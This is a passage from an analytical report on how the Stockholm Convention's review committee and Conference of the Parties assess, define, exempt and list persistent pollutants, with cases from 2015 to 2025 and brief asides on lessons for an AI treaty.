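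One difficulty was the size of the group. The compounds share a basic structure but differ in the number and position of their bromine or chlorine atoms. These variants are called congeners. The POPs Review Committee counts 210 that contain only bromine, and Buser said up to 4,200 were theoretically possible when those with both bromine and chlorine were included. Nobody makes or sells the compounds on purpose, so companies have little commercial reason to study them. Laboratories also lack the reference samples needed to measure many of them, and Bertin Dossa Bossou, the member from Benin, pointed out that there was no information from Africa.

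Buser graded the evidence on persistence by the number of bromine and chlorine atoms in each congener. Those with four to eight definitely met the criterion, those with two or three probably did, and those with a single bromine atom probably didn't. For toxicity, he relied heavily on read-across from chlorinated dioxins. Austria's observer gave the main reason to trust it here, which is that brominated dioxins bind to the same receptor in cells as chlorinated ones. Xuezhi Xiao, the member from China, replied that read-across adds its own uncertainties.

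Xiao called the evidence for long-range transport indirect. Martien Janssen, the member from the Netherlands, accepted that the molecules could reach remote regions but questioned whether the amounts were significant, and noted that little was known about natural sources such as fires. Part of the case for transport was that animals swallow plastic containing the compounds and carry it with them. One member rejected plastic as a means of transport, although the Committee had accepted it for UV-328 and for Dechlorane Plus, another flame retardant, and had recently adopted guidance on long-range transport that includes it.

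By the last day, members had agreed in a smaller group that at least some of the congeners met all the criteria, but they were still divided over transport and harm to human health. Timo Seppälä, the member from Finland, pointed out that the treaty requires harm to people or the environment, and the chair, Peter Dawson, confirmed that either was enough. That should have made the dispute about human health unnecessary, but the dispute about transport remained.

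Xiao, Amit Raj of India and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives objected to adopting the profile. Xiao said the evidence that the compounds travel and do harm was not strong enough, though he did not deny that they do. He wanted to see studies of cancer in humans and to rule out local sources of pollution. He thought the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the chemicals to move forward. He added that controls on dioxins already covered these compounds, and that monitoring them separately would cost a lot and achieve little. Raj cited studies that described how little is known about the compounds, but Dawson would not let the Committee discuss those studies because they weren't in the draft and other members hadn't seen them.

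Nosiku Munyinda, the member from Zambia, asked the objectors for evidence that the criteria were not met. She said that the available studies were clear and that the treaty did not allow a lack of certainty to hold up the proposal. She also asked what further information would satisfy them, and Raj referred her to the Convention.

Dawson then suggested, as a compromise, that the Committee could adopt the profile, collect more information on the disputed points and amend the text later if necessary. Fifteen members spoke in favour. Raj asked how the Committee could adopt something without consensus, and what would happen if the new information never arrived. Xiao said he opposed voting, and he objected even to Dawson's setting out options, because choosing between them could look like a vote.

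The Committee postponed the decision for a year without voting and asked for more information, particularly on the link between transport and harm to people. If only the 15 members who had spoken in favour and the three who had objected had voted, the profile would have passed with 83% of the vote. If all 30 members at the meeting had voted, it would have needed 20 votes in favour, and five of the other 12 members would quite possibly have supported it. Dawson himself observed that most members wanted to approve it.

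Xiao was right that the proponents have to make the initial case, because the treaty requires the Committee to find that harm is likely. Munyinda went too far in asking for disproof. But requiring human cancer studies would set a much higher standard than "likely". Such studies would be very hard to carry out for compounds that people absorb together with many similar pollutants, and few people have a reason to pay for them. If the Committee insisted on them, chemicals could stay off the list because nobody had studied them. Xiao's point about the cost of monitoring belonged to the next stage.

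The objection about local sources is the strongest. Some of the most alarming data on these compounds concern exposure close to where they form. IPEN's *Chemical review panel delays action highly toxic substances threatening health and environment* quotes Jindrich Petrlik, who led a study of eggs from 26 countries for the environmental group Arnika. Near an electronic waste site in Ghana, eating one egg was enough to exceed the tolerable intake for a year. That is good evidence of danger to the people who live there, but it doesn't show whether the compounds travel. The evidence on transport comes from remote parts of Sweden and Finland, which several members brought up, and it is much less dramatic.

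Narrowing the proposal might have helped, because it would have removed the weakest part of the case. Xiao thought that the congeners with four or more bromine or chlorine atoms seemed to meet the persistence criterion, and Buser was willing to review the scope. But a narrower scope would not have produced a risk quotient, and the Bulletin reports that the lack of one was a particular reason Xiao and Raj would not adopt the profile.

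Accounts of the meeting differ on what the Committee had agreed. The BRS Secretariat's *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), a press release from the office that serves the Convention, states that the experts agreed the compounds met all the criteria and differed only over whether global controls were warranted. Jaiteh told the meeting that members could not agree on transport or on harm to human health. Buser said that all but one member agreed on the criteria, and that this member disagreed about human health. The difference matters for later cases because, if the criteria were met and the Committee still wanted more evidence, it was in effect asking for evidence of the whole causal chain. One participant worried that future reviews would then have to provide it too.

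The deferral also left the 2027 Conference with no new pollutants to consider, as the SDG Knowledge Hub noted. The working group's revised profile, the POPs Review Committee's *Second draft RP PBDD Fs and PBCDD Fs*, still covered both the brominated and the mixed compounds. The Committee was due to decide on it in Rome in September 2026. The Stockholm Convention's page for that meeting does not report a decision, so it is unclear whether another year of work satisfied the objectors.

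### National interests on the Committee

Some participants in 2025 suspected that the argument about evidence was really about plastics. Using less brominated flame retardant is an effective way to prevent brominated dioxins from forming, and China still makes large quantities of one such retardant, DBDPE. Listing the dioxins in Annex C could add to the pressure on the industry, because Article 5 requires parties to promote substitute materials that prevent listed by-products from forming, and to require those materials where appropriate. The listing would not itself ban any flame retardant.

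The pattern of objections gives this suspicion some support. Experts from China and India doubted the evidence on chlorpyrifos in 2022, and different experts from the same two countries doubted the evidence on the dioxins in 2025. This suggests that the experts were expressing their governments' positions. But scientists from one country may also reach similar positions because they rely on the same domestic research and have learned to apply the same standard of proof.

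Governments that favour a listing have interests too. The EU had already banned chlorpyrifos when it nominated the chemical, so a global ban would cost its farmers little and would put their foreign competitors under the same rule. It would be unfair to attribute a Chinese expert's doubts to politics without asking whether politics also influences a European expert's confidence.

Support for the dioxin profile extended well beyond Europe. The 15 members who backed Dawson's compromise came from all five UN regions and included all five members from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. Kazuhide Kimbara of Japan was the only one of the eight members from Asia and the Pacific to back it, and all three objectors came from that region. Janssen did not back it, although his country belongs to the EU. The division was not simply between rich and poor countries, or between Europe and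 everyone else.

The treaty's criteria limited what the members could argue about. A member who disliked the likely effect on industry could not object on that ground and had to find a weakness in the data on transport or toxicity, where others could check the claim and answer it. That helped reduce a dispute over thousands of compounds to a disagreement about one link in the evidence. The criteria did not specify how strong that link had to be. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that on the last day experts were still asking one another how many studies a profile needs before it counts as conclusive.

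Xiao urged the Committee to use the rule on scientific uncertainty "prudently" and suggested that the Convention's global monitoring plan, which tracks pollutants in air and in people, could partly check the Committee's past recommendations. Monitoring could show that the Committee had listed a chemical that hardly travels. It is much less likely to show that the Committee had failed to list one that travels far, because the plan collects data only on chemicals that are already listed.

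## Defining what is listed and granting exemptions

Once the Committee has decided that a chemical warrants global action, it can consider what the controls would cost. It prepares a second document, the risk management evaluation, and then recommends which annex should list the chemical and which uses, if any, should be allowed to continue temporarily. The recommendation also has to define the chemical, which is difficult when the listing covers a family of hundreds of molecules.

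### What the Committee weighs under Annex F

Annex F, in the treaty text published by the Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, lists seven subjects on which information should be provided: the effectiveness and cost of each possible control, the alternatives, the effects on society, the disposal of waste and old stocks, public information, countries' capacity to monitor and enforce, and the controls that governments have already adopted. Costs include harm to health and the environment. The list is indicative, and the annex has no formula for weighing the items against each other. The information must reflect the "differing capabilities and conditions" of the parties.

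In practice, most of the argument is about alternatives. Annex F covers each alternative's technical feasibility, cost, effectiveness and risks, and whether people can get it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) describes the Committee's review of the insecticide chlorpyrifos, which shows how hard these things are to assess for the whole world at once. Caren Rauert, the German member who drafted the evaluation, reported that alternatives existed for every use and that 42 countries had already banned chlorpyrifos. Seven members wanted a ban without exemptions. An observer from China replied that the alternatives cost three to four times as much and worked less well, and John Mumbo, the member from Kenya, wanted time to test them in tropical conditions. These claims could all be true, because an alternative can exist for every use and still be too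 expensive for many farmers.

Peter Dawson, the chair, said that each exemption needed a scientific basis and cited China's written submissions as an example. Mumbo asked how countries with less capacity were supposed to produce anything similar. Bondi Nyuma Gevao of Sierra Leone had this problem. He wanted an exemption for maize and had asked his ministry for details, but had not heard back. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon objected that the drafting group had dropped an exemption for controlling weevils on cotton. The group's chair answered that the group had discussed both uses thoroughly and found affordable alternatives, so the Committee left both exemptions out. Gevao warned that the 52 countries he represented might ask the Conference for the maize exemption anyway.

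The choice of annex depends first on whether companies make the chemical on purpose. By-products go in Annex C. For chemicals made on purpose, the Committee normally recommends Annex A, with temporary exemptions where it thinks users need time. The Conference allowed no exemptions when it listed PFHxS, a fluorinated chemical, in Annex A. Annex B is for uses with no foreseeable end date, and it contains only DDT and PFOS, another fluorinated chemical, with closely related compounds. When the Committee considered chlorpyrifos, Xuezhi Xiao, the member from China, cited the DDT listing as a model for balancing health against the environment, but the Committee recommended Annex A with exemptions instead.

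### Exemptions that expire and purposes that don't

A specific exemption lets a party go on making or using a listed chemical for a named purpose. The government must register for it with the Secretariat; companies can't. In February 2026, South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment gave companies 30 days to say which of the new exemptions they needed and to provide evidence of why they were not using safer alternatives (*Informing the industry, interested, and affected parties about the specific exemptions available*, 2026). The department would then decide which exemptions to register for on the country's behalf.

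Registrations expire five years after the listing takes effect, unless the party chose an earlier date, the listing sets a different one or the Conference grants an extension. In 2025, the Conference gave South Korea a four-year extension, until June 2030, for firefighting foams that contain PFOS or PFOA, a related chemical, although many delegates had reservations.

Article 4 also permanently closes an exemption to new registrations once no party is registered for it. The UK government (2024) reproduces a Conference decision stating that this had happened to the exemptions for PFOS in carpets, leather, textiles, paper, coatings and plastics.

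Annex B also allows "acceptable purposes", which have no expiry date. A party that decides it needs one can join the register at any time by notifying the Secretariat. The Conference reviews the continued need for DDT at least every three years and for PFOS every four. In 2025 it concluded that malaria control still justified DDT in "a few specific settings".

If nobody acts, a specific exemption lapses, but an acceptable purpose continues until the Conference removes it, even if no industry still needs it. The last acceptable purpose for PFOS is its use in baits for leaf-cutting ants, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025), which covers the Committee's 2025 meeting. An observer from China told the meeting that the country had stopped producing PFOS by December 2023, and a scientific panel reported that Brazil had imported none from China in 2023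 or 2024. Valentina Bertato, the member from Belgium, wanted the Committee to consider replacing the acceptable purpose with a permission that expires.

Some exemptions rest on detailed evidence. One allows a PFOA-related compound to be used, until 2036 at the latest, to make a processing aid for inhaler medicines. Only traces of the processing aid remain in the finished inhaler. Drug manufacturers told the Committee in 2025 that inhaler production uses about 15 tonnes of the processing aid a year and releases less than 6 grams of the listed compound. They also described trials of a replacement. The Committee can use such evidence to judge whether the exemption is still justified.

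### Listing a group instead of a molecule

Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) make plastics flexible and help metalworking fluids withstand heat and pressure. They are mixtures, unlike DDT, which is a single molecule with a registry number. Manufacturers react chlorine with a paraffin feedstock, and the resulting molecules vary in chain length and number of chlorine atoms, so a stated chlorine content of 45% is an average.

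The listing, whose official wording is in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), therefore has a definition in two parts, and a substance or mixture that meets either part counts:

- It contains straight-chain molecules with 14 to 17 carbon atoms and has at least 45% chlorine by weight.
- It contains straight-chain molecules with at least five chlorine atoms on 14 or 15 carbons, or at least six on 16 or 17.

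The numbers in the second part follow from the first. For each chain length, the listed minimum is the smallest number of chlorine atoms that takes a molecule above 45% chlorine by weight. A 14-carbon chain, for example, is about 48% chlorine with five chlorine atoms and about 42% with four. The second part matters because a product that averages 42% can still contain many molecules above 45%.

Committee members had argued about this for more than a year. Liz Lawton, the UK observer who drafted the assessment, said that chlorine content was the more practical measure at the factory, while identifying individual molecules worked better for environmental monitoring. Bertato and Andreas Buser, the Swiss member, feared that a listing based on average chlorine content would let manufacturers keep making products that contained the same harmful molecules. Xiao objected to going beyond what the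 UK had nominated and the Committee had reviewed. His procedural point was valid but seems weaker here, because a molecule with five chlorine atoms behaves the same way whatever the average chlorine content of the product it came in.

The Committee compromised by keeping the 45% figure as the definition, naming the molecules in a separate note, and proposing to give makers of lower-chlorine products five years to adjust. The Conference went further, putting the molecules in the definition and leaving out the adjustment period. The Committee had also recommended that parties require manufacturers to disclose how much of these molecules their products contain, but the Conference only encouraged parties to do so in the final text.

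A definition this broad could cover products containing tiny amounts of MCCPs. Annex A normally excludes "unintentional trace contaminants", but IPEN (2025) pointed out that in mixtures as variable as chlorinated paraffins it isn't always clear what counts as one. The Conference set a limit of 3% by weight for the listed molecules combined. A mixture within that limit qualifies for the exclusion only if their presence is unintentional. For short-chain paraffins, listed in 2017, the limit is 1%. Kazuhide Kimbara, the Japanese member, explained in 2025 that the 3% limit reflected what production processes could achieve, and others recalled that it was meant to make ratification easier. The Conference will review the 3% limit at its fourteenth meeting and at every second meeting after that, aiming to lower it. Alaska Community Action on Toxics, a campaigning group, wants 0.1%.

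Drafters of an AI agreement would have a similar choice about what to measure. Training compute, like average chlorine content, is relatively easy to check at the point of production. Testing what a finished model can do measures the danger more directly but takes expertise that many governments lack.

### Related compounds and the indicative lists

The third listing of 2025 covers long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (LC-PFCAs), which repel water and grease. They have the formula CₙF₂ₙ₊₁COOH, where n, the number of fluorinated carbons, is from 8 to 20. Many other chemicals turn into these acids after release, so a ban on the acids alone would leave their sources on the market. The listing therefore includes "related compounds", meaning any substance that may transform into one of the acids and has a fluorinated chain of the right length attached to anything other than a single fluorine,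 chlorine or bromine atom. The PFOA listing likewise covers any substance that degrades to PFOA, apart from some named exclusions.

This prevents manufacturers from avoiding the ban by slightly changing the molecule, and it covers compounds that nobody has made yet. But customs officers and importers have to use a definition that only a chemist can apply. Plastics Europe, an industry association, complained in 2024 that companies often couldn't tell from a registry number whether the listing covered a substance.

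The Conference asked for indicative lists of substances that fall under the definitions. There are now three, for LC-PFCAs, PFOA and PFHxS. The Secretariat compiles the information, and the Committee reviews and updates them. The lists include compounds that are only theoretically possible, partly to warn companies away from them at the design stage.

Xiao asked in 2025 whether the lists were part of the Convention and whether the Conference had to adopt them. He and an observer from China noted that some substances appeared on more than one list, and worried that this confusion could put a country in breach. Buser and the US observer replied that the lists were only guidance, and Dawson added that the legal duty comes from the definition in the listing. That seems legally correct, and it means that a compound missing from the list can still be banned. But a company with thousands of components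 will probably check only the list, so an error there could matter nearly as much as an error in the treaty.

Xiao also said the Committee had no mandate for a further list on PFOS, because the Convention already defines PFOS clearly. Martien Janssen of the Netherlands disagreed. The Committee took note of the other three lists, removed the reference to the PFOS list from its decision, and set up a working group to continue the review. Xiao wanted the Conference to clarify the status of such lists in general, which it could do in 2027.

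### What the Conference added in May 2025

The Conference listed all three chemicals the Committee had recommended. It approved chlorpyrifos and the LC-PFCAs on 2 May, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 2 May 2025* (2025). It did not approve MCCPs until the second week, after many delegations' experts had gone home. The negotiating group on listings met for more than 30 hours in total. The UN notified parties of the three listings on 16 December 2025, so they take effect for most parties a year later. The table compares the exemptions the Committee recommended with those the Conference adopted.

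| Chemical | Recommended by the Committee | Adopted by the Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorpyrifos | Named pests on 4 crops (rice, citrus, peanuts, sugar cane); locusts; cattle ticks; borers and termites in building foundations | Named pests on 18 crops, including the original 4; the other recommended uses; leaf-cutting ants |
| MCCPs, five-year exemptions | PVC cables in construction; packaging film; insulation; coal-mine conveyor belts; some sealants, coatings, and aerospace and defence adhesives and tape | Broadly the same, plus PVC in most other construction uses and in cables for medical devices; another door and window sealant; leather, except children's products; emergency pyrotechnics; ammunition paint |
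| MCCPs, longer exemptions | Heavy-duty metalworking fluids until 2036; replacement parts for cars, medical and measuring equipment, and aerospace and defence products until 2041 at the latest | The same, plus parts for farm, building and forestry machinery; pyrotechnic defence devices and heat-resistant coatings for space and defence equipment until 2041; coatings for repairing such equipment, with a review by 2041 |
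| LC-PFCAs | Semiconductors for replacement parts for five years; those for ships' combustion engines, and parts for discontinued vehicles, until 2041 at the latest | Essentially the same |
| UV-328 (listed in 2023) | No recommendation on aircraft | Tape, adhesives and coatings on aircraft until the end of 2030 |

Most of the exemptions that the Conference added were for uses that the Committee either hadn't known about when it made its recommendation or had considered and found unnecessary. Maize is now exempt, as Gevao predicted, and its exemption covers nine kinds of pest. Cotton is also exempt, but not for the weevils that Aoudou asked about. The Conference doesn't always add exemptions, and it added none for the LC-PFCAs. The discussion of those chemicals moved fairly quickly, and the Committee had spent an extra year on their exemptions before making its recommendation.

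### Reopening the UV-328 listing

The aircraft exemption was different because it changed a decision the Conference had already made. During the Committee's review of UV-328, the plastic additive, the airline industry said that it was already moving to alternatives in sealant tapes and adhesives. This turned out to be wrong. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) says that, after the 2023 listing, UV-328 was found in products affecting nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained 8 or 9 grams, so together they would have held about 35 kilograms.

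The UV-328 listing took effect in February 2025 (United Nations, *Entry into force of amendments to Annex A*, 2025). Countries waiting for aircraft risked breaking it, and some opted out. The European Union and Norway gave notice, about one and two days before the deadline, that they could not yet accept the listing (United Nations, *European Union*, 2025; United Nations, *Norway*, 2025). Ethiopia, which had also given notice that it did not accept a 2023 listing, proposed adding an exemption for aircraft.

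IPEN and Alaska Community Action on Toxics urged the Conference to reject the proposal. They called it unprecedented in the Convention's history and warned of a "dangerous precedent" (IPEN, 2025). Delegates shared the worry that companies would not take part in the Committee's review if they could ask the Conference for an exemption years later.

Even so, the case for the exemption was strong. A party can't opt out of a listing only for aircraft, so to allow a few grams of UV-328 in a plane, it has to reject the ban on UV-328 in everything else. A narrow exemption is clearly better. The Conference agreed, and the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), a separate notice issued that October, limits the exemption to use, allows no new production, and ends it by 2030 "in any case". The exemption could not take effect until a year after the notice, more than 19 months after the ban.

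In a linked decision, the Conference "strongly urges" parties not to use the amendment procedure this way again, but this has no legal force. The decision also asks parties using the exemption to report each year on quantities and on progress towards ending the use. Another request seems likely, because by late 2025 makers of semiconductors and medical devices were telling regulators that they had found Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant also listed in 2023, in their supply chains.

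### Were the added exemptions justified?

When the Committee met a few months later, IPEN said that parties had added many of the exemptions "just in case", without review or justification. An observer from South Africa said it looked as if the Conference had undone the Committee's work, and wanted parties to show that they had assessed several alternatives before requesting an exemption. During the Conference, Giulia Carlini, an environmental lawyer, had called the additions a political choice that undermined scientific advice, in Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical under Stockholm*. The trend may be a long one, since Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* (2025) found more exemptions in the Convention's second decade than in its first. The EU asked parties to stop the practice, although one observer recalled that the EU had itself requested defence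 exemptions for MCCPs.

Xiao partly accepted the criticism. He said parties may request exemptions "just in case" because they don't know whether they will need them, and because it is easier to collect information once the law requires companies to disclose it. Manufacturers said a car can have 9,000 components, and suppliers often don't disclose their chemicals until they have to. Ireland's observer described a semiconductor industry that had followed the reviews of UV-328 and Dechlorane Plus but learned late, from a supplier outside the EU, that it used both. Timo Seppälä of Finland added that some governments had examined their uses only after the Committee finished, and that defence industries had withheld information.

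This explains the MCCP exemptions much better than the chlorpyrifos ones. Plastic parts pass through many companies, but a farmer who sprays maize knows which pesticide he is using, and governments commonly approve pesticides crop by crop. A better defence of the chlorpyrifos exemptions is Mumbo's argument that many countries had not tested the alternatives and lacked the staff to document the need.

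The other reply was that parties are entitled to ask for exemptions. Dawson called this their prerogative, and the US observer said the Convention does not require a party to justify its need for one. Both are correct, but the Conference does not have to grant the request.

The registration rule limits the damage because an exemption applies only to parties that register for it. Over the next few years, the register will show how many of the 18 crop exemptions any party needed. The greater harm may be to the review itself, if companies conclude that they can ignore the Committee and lobby the Conference.

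Several members and observers therefore want better information earlier. They suggested contacting industries during screening or the risk profile, and allowing two years for the Annex F stage when a chemical has many uses. An aerospace association supported a longer stage because its internal reviews tend to identify many uses at first, and the number falls as it questions suppliers. If that is typical, a government that has to decide early will ask for more exemptions than it needs.

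## The Conference's vote and each party's right to opt in or out

Exemptions let a government soften a listing. It can also stay out of the listing altogether, depending on what it declared when it joined the Convention and what it does after the Conference's decision.

### How the Conference adopts a listing

The Secretariat must send out a proposed listing at least six months before the meeting. The voting rule is the same as for amending the Convention, so the parties must exhaust all efforts at consensus before they can adopt the listing by a three-fourths majority of those present and voting. The treaty text published by the Centre for International Law defines "parties present and voting" as those that vote for or against, so abstentions don't count. The EU can vote on behalf of its members, with one vote for each member state that has joined the Convention.

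The Conference first used this power in May 2015, on pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2015 Meetings of the Conferences of the Parties* (2015) reports that India opposed the listing for most of the two-week meeting, arguing that the Committee's review was flawed. On the last evening, India offered to accept a listing in Annex B that allowed the chemical in fibreboard and particleboard for at least ten years. The EU, Switzerland, Japan and the African countries rejected this, and the Conference's president, Johanna Lissinger Peitz of Sweden, suggested waiting until the next meeting, in 2017. Switzerland instead asked whether the parties had exhausted all efforts at consensus.

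The parties first had to decide, by simple majority, whether to vote. They agreed by 91 to 1, with 8 abstentions, and then adopted the listing by 90 to 2, again with 8 abstentions. Since 92 parties had voted for or against, 69 votes would have been enough. The EU had 26 votes, because Italy and Malta had not yet ratified the Convention. If all 100 votes had been cast for or against, the EU alone could have blocked the listing.

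According to the Council of the EU (2015), this was the first time the parties had voted on a listing. Several governments regretted the vote. China called consensus a "fundamental principle" and warned against making votes customary. The delegate of Antigua and Barbuda took part "with a measure of sadness" but said that it was not good enough to dissent without giving adequate reasons. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported no vote on any of the 2025 listings, so consensus still seems to be the normal method.

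The 2015 vote did not bind India, because India had reserved the right to ratify each listing separately. But it allowed the listing to take effect for other countries at least two years sooner. The possibility of a vote may also discourage a lone objector from holding out, but it is hard to know how often, because governments that give way rarely explain why.

### From adoption to a binding rule

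The listing of PFHxS, a fluorinated chemical, shows how countries become bound. The Conference adopted it at its meeting of 6 to 17 June 2022. On 16 November 2022 the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary, notified the parties. The notification gave each party one year under Article 22(3) to say in writing that it could not accept the listing. For parties that did nothing, the listing took effect on 16 November 2023, the date given in the UK Government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024).

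Japan opted out 19 days before the deadline. As of May 2026, the depositary's record, the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, showed no withdrawal of that notice, so the listing did not bind Japan.

If a party made the opt-in declaration under Article 25(4), a listing binds it only from the 90th day after it deposits its acceptance with the UN. Slovenia ratified the PFHxS listing on 22 August 2023 and became bound on 20 November, four days after most other parties. South Korea accepted the listing on 6 November 2024 and became bound on 4 February 2025. China and India had not accepted it by May 2026.

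The treaty sets no deadline for the depositary to notify parties of a listing. Notification took less than four months for the 2009 listings and more than nine for those of 2023. The Conference listed chlorpyrifos in May 2025, and the one-year period for opting out ends on 16 December 2026. A party that misses its deadline can't opt out later. It would have to seek an exemption or leave the Convention, and leaving takes a further year.

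### Which parties have to opt in

Eighteen of the 186 parties have an opt-in declaration in force: Argentina, Australia, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Botswana, Canada, China, Guatemala, India, Mauritius, Micronesia, Moldova, Russia, Slovenia, South Korea, Uzbekistan, Vanuatu and Venezuela. Spain, Estonia and Slovakia made the declaration but later withdrew it. The treaty provides for the declaration only when a country joins, although the UN record dates India's about ten weeks after its ratification.

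These 18 are a tenth of the parties but account for a much larger share of the chemical industry. China is the world's largest chemical producer, and India, South Korea, Russia and Canada also have large industries. The table shows when three of the 18 accepted each set of listings, and how many of the 18 had accepted at least part of each set by May 2026.

| Listings, by year adopted | In force for most parties | China accepted | India accepted | South Korea accepted | Opt-in parties accepting at least part |
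|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009: nine chemicals, including lindane and PFOS | August 2010 | December 2013 | December 2020, five of the nine | May 2012 | 13 |
| 2011: endosulfan | October 2012 | December 2013 | No | July 2015 | 11 |
| 2013: hexabromocyclododecane (HBCDD) | November 2014 | September 2016 | December 2020 | July 2015 | 9 |
| 2015: hexachlorobutadiene, pentachlorophenol, polychlorinated naphthalenes | December 2016 | March 2023 | December 2020, hexachlorobutadiene only | July 2018 | 8 |
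| 2017: decaBDE, short-chain chlorinated paraffins, hexachlorobutadiene as a by-product | December 2018 | March 2023 | December 2020, hexachlorobutadiene only | November 2019 | 7 |
| 2019: dicofol, PFOA | December 2020 | No | No | March 2021 | 5 |
| 2022: PFHxS | November 2023 | No | No | November 2024 | 2 |
| 2023: methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus, UV-328 | February 2025 | No | No | No | 0 |

China had accepted everything listed up to 2017, but it accepted the 2015 listings more than six years after they took effect for most parties. India accepted seven chemicals on one day in December 2020 and none before or since. It has not accepted endosulfan, which it opposed in the Committee, or pentachlorophenol, which it opposed in the Conference. The majority could list both chemicals but could not require India to control them.

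South Korea had accepted every listing up to 2022, each between 3 and 33 months after it took effect for most parties. This suggests that the declaration doesn't have to cause long delays if a government deals with each listing as it comes.

The numbers in the last column are lower for recent listings partly because governments often accept several sets at once, years late. Bangladesh accepted six sets on one day in November 2022, and Argentina accepted four in January 2023. The recent listings will probably gain more acceptances. But Australia, a party since 2004, had not accepted any.

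A country that hasn't accepted a chemical's listing has no duty under the Convention to control that chemical, and it can relax its domestic rules without breaching the treaty. It may have stopped making or using the chemical anyway. Australia, for example, acted against the flame retardant DBDPE at home before the Convention had reviewed it. The lack of a treaty duty could be a more serious gap in an AI agreement, because so few countries are home to the leading developers.

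### Who has opted out

By May 2026, nine parties had rejected at least one listing within the year allowed, submitting 12 notices in total. Nine of the 12 came in the last three weeks before the deadline. The UN had recorded no rejections of the 2025 listings, but parties had more than six months left to submit them, so it was too early to tell how many there would be.

New Zealand was the first party to opt out, rejecting the 2009 listings three days before they took effect. It later opted out of the listing of HBCDD, a flame retardant used in building insulation, and withdrew both notices in December 2016. The EU also opted out of the HBCDD listing, two days before the deadline. It said that its existing legislation created a "temporary legal conflict" with the listing and that it would accept the listing from 21 August 2015. On 19 August it told the UN that its new measures weren't ready,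 and it did not withdraw the notice until April 2016. Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, followed the EU's position and withdrew its notice in 2017.

Japan rejected the 2019 listings of dicofol, a pesticide, and PFOA, a fluorinated chemical used in firefighting foam. It accepted dicofol after about three years and PFOA after more than four. Every opt-out made before 2023 has now ended in acceptance, though sometimes after a long delay. The EU, at least, opted out so that it could first bring its domestic law into line. This is a better result than among the opt-in parties, though the two groups may differ in how much the listed chemicals matter to their industries.

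The 2023 listings brought far more opt-outs than any earlier set. Singapore, Thailand, the UK and Ethiopia joined the EU and Norway in rejecting UV-328, a plastic additive found in aircraft. Singapore and Thailand also rejected Dechlorane Plus, and the UK rejected all three chemicals listed that year. None of the six parties had withdrawn its notice by May 2026. But the aircraft exemption wasn't due to take effect until that October, so it is too early to tell whether these opt-outs will also be temporary.

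### Trade with countries that are not bound

The Convention restricts trade between countries bound by a listing and countries that are not. Under Article 3(2)(d), a country that has not agreed to be bound for a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. India is therefore a non-party for endosulfan, although it is a party to the Convention and has a member on the Committee.

A party bound by a listing can export the chemical to such a country only while an exemption or acceptable purpose is in effect, or for safe disposal. If the export is for use, the importing government must supply the same annual certificate that a country outside the Convention would, and the exporting government must forward it to the Secretariat within 60 days. Once no party has an exemption in effect for an Annex A chemical, bound parties can export it only for disposal.

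A party bound by a listing also can't import the chemical from any country, except for disposal or for a use the Convention permits that party. A manufacturer in a country that stayed out of the listing therefore loses most of its legal export market among the countries that joined. But these rules don't restrict trade between two countries outside the listing. As of May 2026, for example, the Convention did not stop China and India from trading Dechlorane Plus with each other.

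There is little evidence on how well the certificates work. According to UNEP's report of the 2015 Conference, the parties had reviewed the procedure at each of the previous four meetings and found in 2013 that they had too little information to judge it. In 2015 a group of countries said that nobody had yet used it for the ten most recently listed chemicals. The campaigning network IPEN was worried about reports of rising trade in chemicals with permitted uses, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Conference kept the procedure and postponed the next review to 2019.

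### Changing the criteria

Changes to the criteria in Annexes D, E and F, by contrast, need consensus and bind every party. That includes the 18 parties with opt-in declarations, because Article 25(4) covers only the three annexes that list chemicals.

This difference makes practical sense because one country can stay outside the ban on endosulfan while others apply it, but the Committee can't test a chemical against different criteria for different countries.

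The disadvantage is that the criteria are very hard to update. The United Nations record lists many changes to Annexes A, B and C, and a new annex on settling disputes, but no change to D, E or F in more than 20 years. The Committee has instead dealt with new scientific questions through interpretation and guidance, as it did with transport by plastic debris. In 2015 UNEP told the Conference that the Committee could consider, without requiring, evidence of hormone disruption when it screens a chemical for adverse effects. Interpretation works when a criterion is broad enough, as the one for adverse effects is, but it would be much harder to justify for a chemical that clearly failed one of the four tests.

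### What happens under the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, a separate treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, requires consensus for every listing. An expert committee recommends chemicals to its Conference, which meets alongside Stockholm's. Unlike Stockholm, Rotterdam has no vote as a last resort, and a party can't opt out of a listing.

In 2006 the parties agreed that chrysotile asbestos met the treaty's criteria, but they still haven't listed it. At the 2025 meeting many parties supported the listing, six opposed it, and the Conference postponed the item to its next meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The parties considered ten substances or pesticide formulations that year, including chrysotile, and agreed to list only two. In a 2025 paper, the Council of the EU called the growing number of blocked chemicals "alarming".

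In 2023, supporters of these listings tried to get around the problem by proposing a new annex for chemicals that the Conference had failed to list. The annex would have applied the same trade rules, but only to countries that ratified it, giving Rotterdam something like Stockholm's opt-in. The parties could vote on the proposal because it was a treaty amendment, but it fell just short of the three-fourths majority it needed.

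Chlorpyrifos is the most direct comparison, because both Conferences considered it during the same two weeks in 2025. The Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions. The Rotterdam parties could not agree to list it, and Russia argued that it did not meet that treaty's criteria. Yet a Rotterdam listing is much milder. It requires exporting countries to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept the chemical, but does not ban production, use or trade. Russia had an opt-in declaration under Stockholm, so it could let the stronger measure pass without becoming bound by it. That may explain the difference, although Russia could also have thought that the evidence met Stockholm's criteria but not Rotterdam's.

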